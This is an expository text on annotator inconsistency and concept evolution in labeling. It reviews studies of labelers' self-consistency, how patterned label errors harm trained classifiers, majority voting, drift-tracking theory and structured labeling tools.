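Researchers don't need to plan repeat labeling if the data already contain duplicates. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search engines, has for decades paid people to read hundreds of documents on a topic and mark which are relevant. One labeler, called an "assessor" at TREC, normally handles a whole topic. These labelers often judged nearly the same text twice, because the same news story can appear more than once and websites have mirror copies.

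Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched eight years of TREC data for such pairs. They counted two documents as duplicates if their wording was at least 0.9 similar on a scale where 1 means identical. A manual check of 58 duplicates from one collection found only two mistakes. When the choice was between relevant and not relevant, labelers contradicted themselves on 15 to 19 per cent of the pairs, depending on the collection. The two web collections also distinguished partially from highly relevant documents, and on that full scale labelers contradicted themselves on 19 and 24 per cent of the pairs.

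This is close to the experts' 18 per cent, but the denominators differ. Scholer and colleagues left out pairs in which both documents were judged not relevant, which are the easiest to label consistently. If we likewise leave out the 94 photos labeled "no" twice in the worked example, that labeler changed the label on 36 of the remaining 106 photos, or 34 per cent. The TREC labelers may therefore have been much more consistent than the experts.

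Most of the labelers' contradictions were small. Splits between "not relevant" and "partially relevant" made up 82 per cent of them in one web collection, WT10g, and 72 per cent in the other, GOV2, which contains pages from US government sites. Labelers also applied the top grade inconsistently. The counts that Scholer and colleagues give imply that when a labeler called one document of a pair highly relevant, the other got the same grade only 56 per cent of the time in both collections. The rate of contradiction varied widely by topic. About a quarter of the topics with enough duplicates had significantly more contradictions than chance would explain, and in these the labelers contradicted themselves on 36 to 79 per cent of the pairs.

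TREC's files also preserve the order in which people judged the documents. A year earlier, the same three researchers had used this order in *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) to test whether a labeler's idea of relevance shifts. They reasoned that the two documents in a contradictory pair should be further apart in the sequence than those in a consistent pair if the labeler's idea is shifting, but no further apart if contradictions are random slips. In WT10g, the contradictory pairs were on average 455 documents apart and the consistent ones 207. In GOV2, the averages were 248 and 165. The larger study in 2011 found a difference in the same direction in all five sets of judgments, though it was statistically reliable in only three.

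Sanderson and colleagues call this strong evidence that a labeler's view of relevance changes over time. But memory could produce the same pattern. A labeler who sees a duplicate ten documents later may recognize it and repeat the answer. After 400 documents they have forgotten it and judge the text anew, as noisily as the first time. Contradictions would then become more common with distance even if the labeler's view of relevance had not changed. The direction of the changes would help distinguish the two explanations, because forgetting doesn't favor either label, whereas a labeler who grows stricter on a topic will mostly switch from "relevant" to "not relevant".

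The 2010 paper does consider that labelers may forget their criteria, though not that they may forget particular answers. Similar documents that appear between two duplicates might remind a labeler of the standard they had been using. Such documents were somewhat more common when the labeler graded both duplicates relevant than when they rejected the second. In GOV2 they made up 2.7 per cent of the intervening documents in the first case and 1.3 per cent in the second, while in WT10g the difference was tiny (1.7 and 1.5 per cent).

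Another result fits a moving cutoff better than plain forgetting. In WT10g, pairs labeled "not relevant" and "partially relevant" were 510 documents apart on average, but pairs labeled "not relevant" and "highly relevant" were only 221 apart, hardly more than consistently labeled pairs. The larger disagreements therefore looked like slips that could happen at any time, and the smaller ones looked like drift. GOV2 doesn't show the same pattern, since the corresponding distances were 237 and 236.

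### Language labels after two weeks

Researchers who study language technology depend heavily on labeled text but rarely check whether a labeler would give the same label again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of the field, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported self-consistency. Many of the others involve no labeling at all, so the true rate of neglect is lower than this suggests, but still high. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. (Some preference datasets, such as PRISM, also contain repeated ratings.)

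Most of these papers repeated items within a single session, so labelers could remember their earlier labels. Two compared different intervals between repeats, one ranging from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, self-consistency fell as the interval grew. As with the TREC documents, the cause could be fading memory, a change in the labeler's category, or both.

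In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks between rounds of labeling. They recruited 30 American crowdworkers and gave them 50 texts for each of four tasks. Sixteen of the workers completed both rounds.

| Task | Number of labels | Self-consistency | Agreement between labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| What sentiment does it express? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
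| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Overall, people repeated their own label 74.2 per cent of the time. A few careless workers can't explain the inconsistency, because all 16 were between 67.5 and 81.5 per cent. An earlier study of hate speech, with a similar interval and the same recruitment platform, found 74.5 per cent.

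The experiment used texts on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so a random sample would probably have shown higher self-consistency. The raw percentages are also hard to compare across tasks, because the two tasks with the lowest self-consistency were those with three labels, where chance produces less agreement. Kappa is designed to correct for this. Percentages also don't show the direction of changes, so we can't tell from 74.2 per cent how many of the 16 labelers had changed their idea of the category and how many were guessing both times. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may be due to inattention.

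They had hoped to learn more by combining the percentages for self-consistency and agreement between labelers. If people stick to their own labels but disagree with one another, the item is probably subjective. If they contradict both their own earlier labels and one another, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. High agreement between labelers with low self-consistency is an odd combination, but it could arise if a whole population changed its values between the rounds, for example after #MeToo, or presumably if all the labelers learned the same lesson from the same items.

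The attempt to validate this way of recognizing stable disagreement failed. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories had no reliable relation to either measure (p = 0.26). The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappa ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks. The theory may be wrong, or labelers may be unable to apply "ambiguous" and "subjective" consistently either.

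### Change that may be learning

*How Annotation Trains Annotators*, by Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), considers whether a changed label, treated so far as a fault, could instead be progress. Twenty-five people, including psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and teenagers, labeled invented dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, they could select any of 20 techniques, such as flattery. Everyone labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

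A dialogue can have several labels, so requiring exact matches would be too strict. The study therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and gave partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. If a labeler chose flattery and guilt the first time and only flattery the second, the two answers share one of two techniques and count as a half match. Mean self-consistency on this scale was 0.442, with a higher mean for the psychologists and communication experts (0.514) than for the other labelers (0.394).

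The totals did not show this. The labelers assigned 1,821 techniques in the first pass and 1,816 in the second, although on average only about 65 per cent of the labels for a technique were kept. The experts assigned more techniques per dialogue in the second pass (2.29, up from 2.06) and the others assigned fewer (2.51, down from 2.68), so the changes roughly cancelled out. A requester who pools all labelers can easily miss such changes, so testing each labeler separately is safer.

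Some labels changed in a clear direction. Labelers kept "liking", a vague technique, in only 40.8 per cent of cases. They most often replaced it with "labeling", another persuasion technique, whose total rose by 46 per cent. Bowker's test is designed to detect such lopsided exchanges. The study's interpretation is that people were giving up broad, intuitive categories for more specific ones.

There is some evidence that the labelers were improving. On the second pass they worked faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6), felt surer of their answers, and wrote more detailed comments. A language model given 30 labeled dialogues as examples predicted the main set's labels slightly better when the examples had second-pass labels (0.536, where 1 is a perfect match) than when they had first-pass labels (0.521). Markiewicz and colleagues point out that labelers who repeated all their first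 answers could not have improved.

But speed and confidence also grow when someone practices a wrong rule. The test with the language model has a subtler problem. The same 25 people labeled the main set after the first pass and after a session that answered their questions about the task, so second-pass labels may match the main set better simply because both follow the later standard. The study had no independent correct labels, so we can't tell whether the later standard was better. Outside experts could help by choosing between a labeler's two answers without knowing which came first.

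### How many repeats are enough

Repeating a whole set of items takes a lot of work, so a project might repeat only a few and hope the labelers don't notice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, by Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), did this carefully, and its results show how much a small number of repeats can miss. Two of its authors read 1,000 sentences from research papers, all containing the phrase "rather than", and marked whether the phrase annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early sentences appeared again later under new identifiers.

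One labeler gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated sentences and the other to 67. The first labeler switched three sentences to annoying and four away from it. The second switched two to annoying and none away from it. An exact version of McNemar's test, suited to small counts, gave p = 1 for the first labeler and p = 0.5 for the second, so neither showed any sign of a shift.

The second labeler found 5.6 per cent of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so the jump happened between them. The repeated sentences couldn't reveal it because each was repeated only within its original batch. It would have been more useful to include a few sentences from the first batch in the second, without identifying them as repeats.

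The number of changes was also far too small. If changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would go the same way half the time, so p was 0.5. The smallest number of changes that can bring p below 0.05 is six, all in the same direction. The labeler from the worked example shifted clearly over 200 photos, but if the requester repeated 40 of them, that labeler would show only about 2 changes one way and 6 the other, and p would be about 0.29.

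Zamaraeva and colleagues noticed the jump because they had shuffled the sentences. As with the tweets in the study by Beck and colleagues, a change in the rate therefore probably meant a change in the labeler. This method needs no repeats and uses every label, but it detects only a net change in how often someone says "yes", so it would miss the labeler who let in lions and ruled out cartoons. It also needs a large number of labels. A test of the second labeler's trend over the whole sequence gave p = 0.07, so even the jump from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent may have been luck.

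The first labeler's rate for the 2026 papers hardly changed, but the labeler reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. All four sentences from 2019 papers that annoyed the labeler were in the second batch.

### Remembered answers and consistent mistakes

Labelers who remember their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. Suppose the labeler in the worked example remembers a random half of the 200 photos and copies the old answers for those. The 8 and 28 changes shrink to about 4 and 14, and agreement rises to 91 per cent. The imbalance between the two kinds of change remains, but McNemar's statistic falls from 11.1 to 5.6. In a small enough sample, the imbalance would no longer be statistically significant.

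A longer gap between repeats weakens the labeler's memory of their earlier labels but leaves more time for other things to change their mind. One compromise is to repeat some items within the hour and others after several weeks. The early repeats give a rough estimate of the labeler's noise, though memory probably makes it too low. Any extra inconsistency in the later repeats has to come from forgetting or from a shift in the labeler's concept. The direction of the changes can help tell these apart.

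A labeler can also be consistent but wrong. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2023) points out that ratings may fail to measure what somebody wants even after accounting for disagreement. Someone who believes that "cat" means the whole cat family will label every lion "yes" in both passes. Their self-consistency is 100 per cent, their kappa is 1, and McNemar's test has no changes to analyze. If the requester wanted house cats, this labeler is less useful than one who made the same mistake at first but noticed and corrected it, even though the correction shows up as a large and significant shift.

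To find such mistakes, the requester also has to label some of the items, including some of the 164 photos on which the two passes agree, because the lions are among them. Labeling only the 36 photos on which the passes disagree would show which pass came closer to what the requester wanted, but it would miss the lions.

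## What a shifting category does to the trained model

A model can learn to recognize cats even if some of the labels are wrong, as long as the wrong ones don't form a pattern. Concept evolution usually produces a pattern, since it changes the labels of similar items in the same way. The harm depends on how many labels the labeler gave under each version of the concept.

### Why random flips do limited damage

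Suppose that photos of a certain kind deserve the label "cat" with probability p, and that the labeler presses the wrong key for a share r of all photos. A photo gets the label "cat" if it deserves it and the labeler doesn't slip, or if it deserves "not cat" and the labeler does slip. The probability of seeing the label "cat" is therefore

p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

If each label is flipped with probability r = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and 0.1 becomes 0.26. The flips move every probability towards 0.5, except 0.5 itself, which stays the same. No probability crosses 0.5 as long as r is below 0.5. A classifier that answers "cat" whenever the probability is above 0.5 will therefore give the same answers as it would have with unflipped labels, if it has enough flipped labels to learn from.

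A model needs more training data when some of its labels are flipped. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) gives the classical factor by which flips reduce the effective size of a two-label dataset as (1 − 2r)², where r is the fraction of labels flipped. With r = 0.2 this is 0.36, so the dataset has to be about 2.8 times as large as a clean one to be equally informative.

Slips in only one direction are slightly worse. If the labeler misses 30 per cent of cats but never labels any other photo "cat", p′ is 0.7p, which reaches 50 per cent only when p is about 0.71. The classifier will therefore predict "cat" too rarely, however many labels it gets. But the labeler is equally likely to miss any cat, so the classifier still ranks the photos correctly, and lowering its cutoff to 35 per cent solves the problem.

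This remedy doesn't work if the errors depend on what is in the photo. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the usual names for three kinds of label noise. Noise is "completely at random" if every item is equally likely to get a wrong label, "at random" if the chance depends only on the correct label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the item's features. Concept evolution belongs in the last group, because cartoons and lions change labels while tabbies don't. The errors also depend on when the labeler saw the item.

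### Forty errors in one place

Suppose a labeler marks 1,000 items "yes" or "no", and 100 of them are boundary cases. The labeler rejects the first 40 boundary cases, then broadens the category and accepts the other 60. The remaining 900 labels are correct under both versions of the category. A classifier that applies the final version perfectly would accept the 40 items the labeler rejected, so its accuracy against these labels would be 96 per cent.

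All 40 errors fall on the 100 boundary cases, so 40 per cent of those cases have the wrong label, although the error rate across all 1,000 labels is only 4 per cent. If the errors were random slips, only about four would fall on boundary cases, and the other 96 would have the right label.

A classifier that can't tell early boundary cases from late ones will tend to follow the majority label. If a labeler rejects the first 40 of 100 boundary cases, then changes their mind and accepts the other 60, the classifier accepts all 100, which matches the labeler's final concept. If the labeler had changed their mind only after 70 cases, most of the labels would be rejections, and the classifier would probably reject all 100.

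| Boundary cases labeled early | Concept that the classifier applies | Score against the labels | Score against the final concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Final | 96% | 100% |
| 40 | Early | 94% | 90% |
| 70 | Final | 93% | 100% |
| 70 | Early | 97% | 90% |

If most of the labels are early ones, the worse classifier gets the better score on a test set drawn from them, because the test labels contain the same errors. A requester who tests this way will probably choose that classifier. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) warn about this problem in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They showed that machine learning can tolerate a lot of disagreement between labelers if the disagreement looks like random noise, but that a learner picks up patterned disagreement like any real pattern, which makes its performance look better than it is.

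More data helps only if it changes the balance between early and late labels. Another 1,000 items with the same mix would leave the early labels in the majority. If the labeler instead marks another 1,000 items by the final concept, this will add 100 boundary cases labeled "yes", and the late labels will outnumber the early ones 130 to 70.

The example treats the boundary cases as a single group, but a real classifier may separate cartoons from lions, and each group would then have its own majority label. The classifier could keep applying the old label to a rare kind of boundary case that came up only at the beginning, even if the labeler gave most of the 1,000 labels later.

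### When asking more people helps

A common response to unreliable labels is to ask several people about each item and take the majority. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this improves the labels. If each of 2N + 1 labelers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

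where i is the number of labelers who are wrong and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. With p = 0.7, three labelers are right 78 per cent of the time and eleven are right 92 per cent of the time. With p = 0.4, eleven labelers are right only about 25 per cent of the time, so the vote is worse than a single labeler.

Sheng and colleagues also trained classifiers on twelve datasets whose labels they had flipped at random. Even when new items cost nothing, relabeling old ones sometimes helped more than labeling new ones. On a mushroom dataset, for example, relabeling was better when labels were 60 per cent reliable and there were already 100 items, but not when labels were 80 per cent reliable and there were only 50. Relabeling items whose labels conflicted and about which the model was unsure worked better still. At 60 per cent reliability, average accuracy was 79.5 per cent with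 this method, compared with 73.7 per cent when the extra labels were spread evenly.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every item, and Sheng and colleagues note that real labelers probably make correlated errors. Fidler Lab's *efficient annotation cookbook* similarly notes that simulations look too optimistic if the simulated workers make uniform random errors.

The assumption that labelers make independent errors fails when they all shift the category in the same way. Suppose eleven labelers see the same 1,000 items in the same order, and all of them broaden the category after 40 boundary cases. Each labels about 96 per cent of the items correctly. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about two items in a million. Instead, all eleven get the 40 early boundary cases wrong. Because they agree on every item, a method that looks for conflicting labels would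 not flag these cases for rechecking.

Giving each labeler a separate random order helps somewhat. If every labeler changes their mind 40 per cent of the way through, each labeler has a 60 per cent chance of giving a boundary case its final label, and a majority vote of eleven gets it right 75 per cent of the time. If they change their minds 70 per cent of the way through, the chance falls to 30 per cent for one labeler and about 8 per cent for the majority. The majority vote tends to match whichever concept the labelers held for longer, and adding more labelers strengthens that tendency.

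*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same limit for data collected from scientific papers. When several sources report the same quantity, correct values outnumber a random error, but a repeated error can become the majority. No purely statistical check can then distinguish it from the truth without outside knowledge, such as where each value came from. For labels, knowing when the labeler gave each one would help.

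### How many recent labels to use

When a labeler's concept is still changing, old labels reflect it less reliably, but discarding them leaves the model with less to learn from. Helmbold and Long (1994) studied this trade-off mathematically in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*. In their setting, a learner predicts the label of one random item at a time and then receives the correct label, while the correct rule keeps changing slightly. Their algorithm uses only the most recent m labels and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them.

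The best m depends on D, the share of items whose correct label changes from one example to the next, and on d, the VC dimension of the rules that the learner can choose from. The VC dimension measures the complexity of this set of rules. It is the largest number of items that the rules can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for rules of the form "yes above a certain cutoff" and 10 for a flat boundary that depends on nine measurements.

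Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is roughly

error ≈ d/m + mD

The d/m term comes from having too few labels and shrinks as m grows. The mD term comes from old labels, because the rule can change for up to a fraction mD of the items while m labels come in. The sum is lowest at m = √(d/D), where the two terms are equal and the error is 2√(dD).

If d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the correct label changes for one item in 10,000 at each step, which could add up to a tenth of all items after 1,000 labels. The broadening in the worked example also affected a tenth of the items, but all at once. The best m is about 316, which gives an error of about 6 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for either 100 or 1,000 labels. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the true constants could change them considerably.

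Because of the square root, the error halves only if the concept moves a quarter as fast. The exact results have nearly the same form. Helmbold and Long proved that their algorithm can keep the error at ε if D is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also proved that for flat boundaries and rectangular boxes, no algorithm can do so if D is more than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. According to *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998), an algorithm can still come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error when the mix of items also changes slowly.

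Labeling projects fit this theory only partly. The theory assumes the newest concept is correct, but the cat labeler's newest concept may have been further from what the requester wanted. It also requires the concept to change in small steps, whereas a ruling on lions can change the label of every lion at once. And using only recent labels discards the old labels for tabbies and bicycles, which are still right. A requester who knows which items a new rule affects can relabel those and keep the rest.

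### Experiments with artificial errors

People's concepts are hard to change on cue, so researchers usually corrupt correct labels themselves. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. In one version, a photo's wrong label could be any of the nine other classes. In the other, all mislabeled photos from a given class got the same wrong label.

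| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% |

When a third of the labels were wrong, the pattern of errors hardly mattered. When half were wrong, concentrating the errors in one rival class was disastrous, because photos in each class had the rival's label as often as the correct one. With random errors, each wrong class got less than 6 per cent of the labels, so the correct label was still by far the most common. The worked example has the same tipping point, but here the errors affected every photo in a class equally.

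Patterned errors can do more damage well before that point if the wrong label is plausible. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to answer questions such as which department should handle a support ticket. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, random errors lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Errors that always replaced an answer with the one the model most easily confused with it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the data. Khan and Misri point out that the patterned errors were both concentrated and plausible, so the experiment can't show which property did the harm.

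*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) suggests that both matter. It tested a model that receives labeled examples along with each question. When 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, random errors lowered the score by 3.9 points, and errors spread over the three most similar classes lowered it by 7.0. In another comparison, the score fell 13.2 points more when all the wrong labels named a single rival class than when they were spread out.

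At lower error rates the damage may be slight. A second language model disagreed with 3.5 per cent of the labels on Khan and Misri's test items. They estimate that the same rate of wrong labels in the training data would lower the model's score by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they mixed up the confusable pairs.

Xu and colleagues used more natural errors, made by a model called BiomedCLIP when it labeled 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as containing cancer or not. It mislabeled about 27 per cent of them. Networks trained on its labels, along with up to 1,000 expert ones, reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a network gives a random cancer image a higher score than a random healthy one.) When the researchers instead flipped the same share of correct labels at random, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.96. Using a larger network didn't solve the problem.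 All six networks they compared scored between 0.84 and 0.87, though the largest had eleven times as many parameters as the smallest.

Inaccurate labels still helped when accurate ones were scarce. Adding BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels to 10 expert labels raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.85, but adding them to 5,000 expert labels lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87. Labels made before a concept changed might likewise help the model while there are few new labels and hurt it once there are many.

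*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound images, also found that systematic errors did more harm than random ones. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on chest X-rays with fifteen possible labels, where random errors did slightly more harm than BiomedCLIP's. Most of the diseases were rare, and when labels are flipped at random, false cases of a rare disease can far outnumber real ones. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, flipping 28 per cent of the labels adds about 274 false cases and leaves only about 14 real ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that random errors in the ratings affected reward models, which learn to score the outputs of language models, while a consistent shift hardly did.

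### Evidence from people whose labels changed

None of these experiments involved a person whose concept changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked at real labelers in CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records the order in which each person labeled 200 photos. Average accuracy was 94.9 per cent, but a small minority, 18 people, did more than 10 points worse in the second half of their session than in the first. This drop doesn't show that their idea of the categories changed, since some of them may have been tired or careless.

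Mathematical models of changing errors also leave out part of the problem. *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) replaces the fixed flip rate with a matrix Q(t), whose entries give the probability of seeing label j at time t if the correct label is i. The matrix can represent a labeler who becomes stricter over time, but it treats all items with the same correct label alike, so a tabby is as likely as a cartoon cat to lose the label "cat".

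Kulesza and colleagues warned in 2014 that inconsistent labels from concept evolution can harm machine learning, and Simard and colleagues repeated the warning in 2017, citing them. The findings on structured labeling that Amershi presented in 2016 cover how often people revised their labels, how consistent the labels were and which tool people preferred, but not the accuracy of a model trained on the labels.

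Markiewicz and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They found a slight advantage when they gave a language model second-pass labels as examples, but their test may have favored the later standard. So there is good evidence that labelers' standards change and that patterned errors can damage a model, but very little evidence of how much damage real concept evolution does.

A more direct test would have people label a few thousand items and then relabel all of them by the concept they ended up with. Researchers could train one model on each set of labels and score both on new items labeled by the final concept. They could train a third model on the final labels after randomly flipping as many as had changed in the relabeling. Comparing the three models would show how much of the drop in performance came from the pattern of the errors and how much from their number.

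## Structured labeling: the tool and its test

After deciding that drawings of cats don't count, the cat labeler would have had to search the first hundred photos for every drawing to correct the old labels. Structured labeling, which Kulesza and colleagues proposed in 2014, makes this easier. Labelers sort items into named groups as they go, so when they change their mind about one kind of item, they can relabel the whole group at once.

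### Groups inside a label

Amershi later demonstrated the method with the example of cat photos. An ordinary labeling tool shows one item at a time, with the question "Is this a cat?" and two boxes, "Cat" and "Not Cat". Each box displays only a count, so after seven photos the labeler may see a 4 and a 3 but no reminder of how they decided to label posters.

The structured version has the same question and the same two boxes, "Cat" and "Not Cat", but the boxes contain groups. Each box has a group for photos that definitely belong in it. When a cat poster comes up, the labeler can start a new group, tag it "cat poster", and put later cat posters there too. Amershi's demonstration also has groups for lions and blogs.

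Suppose a labeler has put a group of twelve cat posters under "Cat" and then decides that pictures of cats shouldn't count. Moving the group to "Not Cat" changes all twelve labels. The labeler can also merge two groups, such as paintings and posters, if the distinction no longer seems useful, or split the poster group if some posters have a live cat in front of them.

In an ordinary tool, every item has its own label. Here, an item x belongs to a group g(x), each group has a label L, and the label that the model learns from is

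y(x) = L(g(x))

Moving the posters changes a single value of L, however many posters there are. *Machine Teaching* recommends a similar approach for the web pages of botanical gardens. If the person labels these pages as a separate part of "gardening" from the start, a later change of mind takes one step, and colleagues can see what the person decided. According to the paper, these extra labels help only the person, not the learning algorithm.

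The groups could still help someone check the model. Amershi suggested measuring a model's accuracy on each one. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, a classifier that applied the labeler's final concept scored 96 per cent against the labels, which looks fine. It would have scored only 60 per cent on the boundary cases, and a separate score for that group would have revealed a problem there.

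Groups help most when the labeler notices a doubt while labeling. The labeler had no doubt about the cartoon on the café window at photo 40, so they would probably have put it with the tabbies as "definitely cat". After the lion, they would have to pick the cartoon out of a large group of ordinary cats, which is hardly easier than searching the original pile. Posters that already have their own group are much easier to find.

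### Suggestions based on similar items

An assisted version of the tool recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items, so the labeler can, for example, look at several posters before deciding about the first one. The patent on the method, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, covers web pages and images. It lists three components for measuring similarity: tf-idf word weights, cosine similarity, and the shortest link. Only one is required, but the three can easily be used together.

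The weight of a word in a page is

w = tf × log(N/df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the page, N is the number of pages in the collection, and df is the number of pages that contain the word. A word that occurs in every page gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0. Rare words count for more.

Each page then becomes a list of weights, and the cosine similarity of pages a and b is

cos(a, b) = Σ aₜbₜ / (√Σaₜ² · √Σbₜ²)

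with the sums taken over all words t. It is 1 if the two pages use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no weighted words in common.

Suppose someone is labeling a collection of 1,000 pages for gardening. They already have one group for botanical gardens and another for growing vegetables, with one page in each, when a new page comes up.

| Word | Pages that contain it | log₁₀(N/df) | Count in botanical page | Count in vegetable page | Count in new page |
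|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 500 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| orchid | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ticket | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| tomato | 100 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With plain word counts, the new page has a similarity of 0.96 to the botanical page and 0.70 to the vegetable page, because all three pages repeat "garden". With the weights, the similarities are 0.88 and 0.16. The tool would suggest the botanical group, and the labeler could accept or ignore the suggestion.

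Once a group has several pages, the tool needs a rule for comparing a new page with the whole group. The shortest link is the distance to the closest member, so one very similar page is enough to match the new page to the group. This suits a varied group, but a single misplaced page can also cause others like it to be matched to the group.

The patent also describes automatic summaries. The software looks for search terms associated with the items in a group and offers one or more of them as a description. A database logs the labels and tags, and how long the labeler spends on them. Such a log would record when the labeler made each decision, which a finished dataset often doesn't.

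Items with similar wording can belong on opposite sides of the boundary. The captions of a cat poster and a photo of a real cat may use almost the same words, even though the labeler cares about the difference between them. Suggestions also repeat the labeler's earlier decisions. If the first botanical garden went under the wrong label, good suggestions will direct the next thirty to that label too.

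### The lab study

One of the five experiments by Kulesza and colleagues was a controlled lab study comparing structured labeling with traditional labeling. According to Amershi's summary, people revised their labels significantly more often and labeled more consistently with structured labeling, and they preferred it to the traditional tool.

More revisions are what you would expect if a tool for consistent labeling works. People change their minds with any tool, but with the ordinary one they may leave an old label alone because finding it is too much trouble or because they have forgotten it. The higher consistency is some evidence that the extra revisions were useful, since moving items around aimlessly would not have made the labels more consistent.

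Some of the consistency comes from the design, because two posters in the same group can't have different labels. But the labeler still has to put both posters there, and could easily put one in with the definite cats by mistake. Amershi argued that the tags help people remember what they decided. One could test this separately by giving some people groups they can tag but not move, and others groups they can move but not tag.

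Structured labeling makes it more likely that all the labels at the end of a session follow the same version of the concept. It doesn't stop people from changing their minds, and isn't meant to. Someone who used it today could still sort the same pages differently in four weeks, as the nine experts did with ordinary labels.

### When the labeler decides wrongly

Structured labeling can produce worse labels than an ordinary tool if the labeler settles on the wrong rule, because the labels will then be consistently wrong. Suppose a collection contains 25 cat posters, and the requester wants to count them as cats. A labeler with an ordinary tool accepts the first 15, changes their mind, and rejects the other 10. The labels contradict each other, but most are right, so a model that follows the majority label will classify posters as cats. A labeler with the structured tool changes their mind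 at the same point and moves the whole group to "Not Cat". All 25 labels are then wrong, and a model trained on them will reject posters.

However, the mistake is easy to find and fix. A requester who looks through the groups will see one called "cat poster" under "Not Cat" and can move it back in one step. With the ordinary tool, the requester would first have to notice that there was a question about posters. The structured tool is therefore safer if somebody checks the groups, but it may be more dangerous if the requester only collects the labels.

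Kulesza and colleagues made a claim about consistency, which is reasonable when people label for themselves, since they decide what counts as spam. Consistency is less reassuring when crowdworkers do the labeling, because they are guessing at someone else's concept.

Structured labeling is also more work. The labeler has to decide whether an item needs a new group, give the group a name, and remember which groups already exist. That participants preferred the tool suggests that this didn't bother them much in the lab. It might bother somebody who is paid per item, or who has accumulated sixty groups after a week. The method also starts from one person's groups. Two labelers may divide the same photos quite differently, say into "posters" and "drawings" or into "realistic" and "unrealistic", and then moving a group means something different for each of them. (*Revolt* later took up the problem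 of labeling with a crowd.)

### Writing a rule for each label

Felix, Dasgupta and Bertini (2018), in *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, objected that structured labeling has limited transparency. The user can tell the system something only by labeling items or groups of items, so it isn't always clear what the model has learned from them. Their tool, ELA, has people describe each label by a list of terms, and the software then finds the matching documents. If T is the list for a label, a document d gets the score

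score(d) = match(T, d) × Σ tf(t, d) × idf(t)², summed over the terms t in T

Here match(T, d) is the number of terms from the list that occur in the document, tf is how often each term occurs there, and idf gives more weight to rare terms. By default, every document with a score above zero gets the label, so one matching term is enough. A document can have several labels. Users can replace a term with a rule built from "and", "or" and "not", and the software suggests terms they might add.

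This approach eliminates contradictions between early and late labels. When the user deletes a term, the software applies the new list to every document, including those the user has already read, so identical documents always get the same label. Errors in the list can still produce wrong labels, but the labels no longer depend on the order in which the user read the documents.

Felix and colleagues tried the tool with Agari, a security company that had more than 60,000 emails from the mailboxes of a network of scammers. Agari's investigators had already identified three types of scam, with six to twelve keywords for each. Some keywords were too general. For example, "wonderful" was meant for romance scams but also matched rental scams, in which people called the house wonderful. The team deleted such words and added rules to exclude phrases such as "rental application" from the romance label.

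They ended up with twelve types of scam. To check the result, they read 100 of the conversations matched by each label, or all of them if there were fewer than 100. On average, 94 per cent fit the label. Ten labels were above 95 per cent, while the rental and romance scams, which share a lot of vocabulary, were at 77 and 79 per cent. These figures don't show how many scams of each type the rules missed. About a third of the collection matched no label, but Felix and colleagues found that those conversations weren't about scams.

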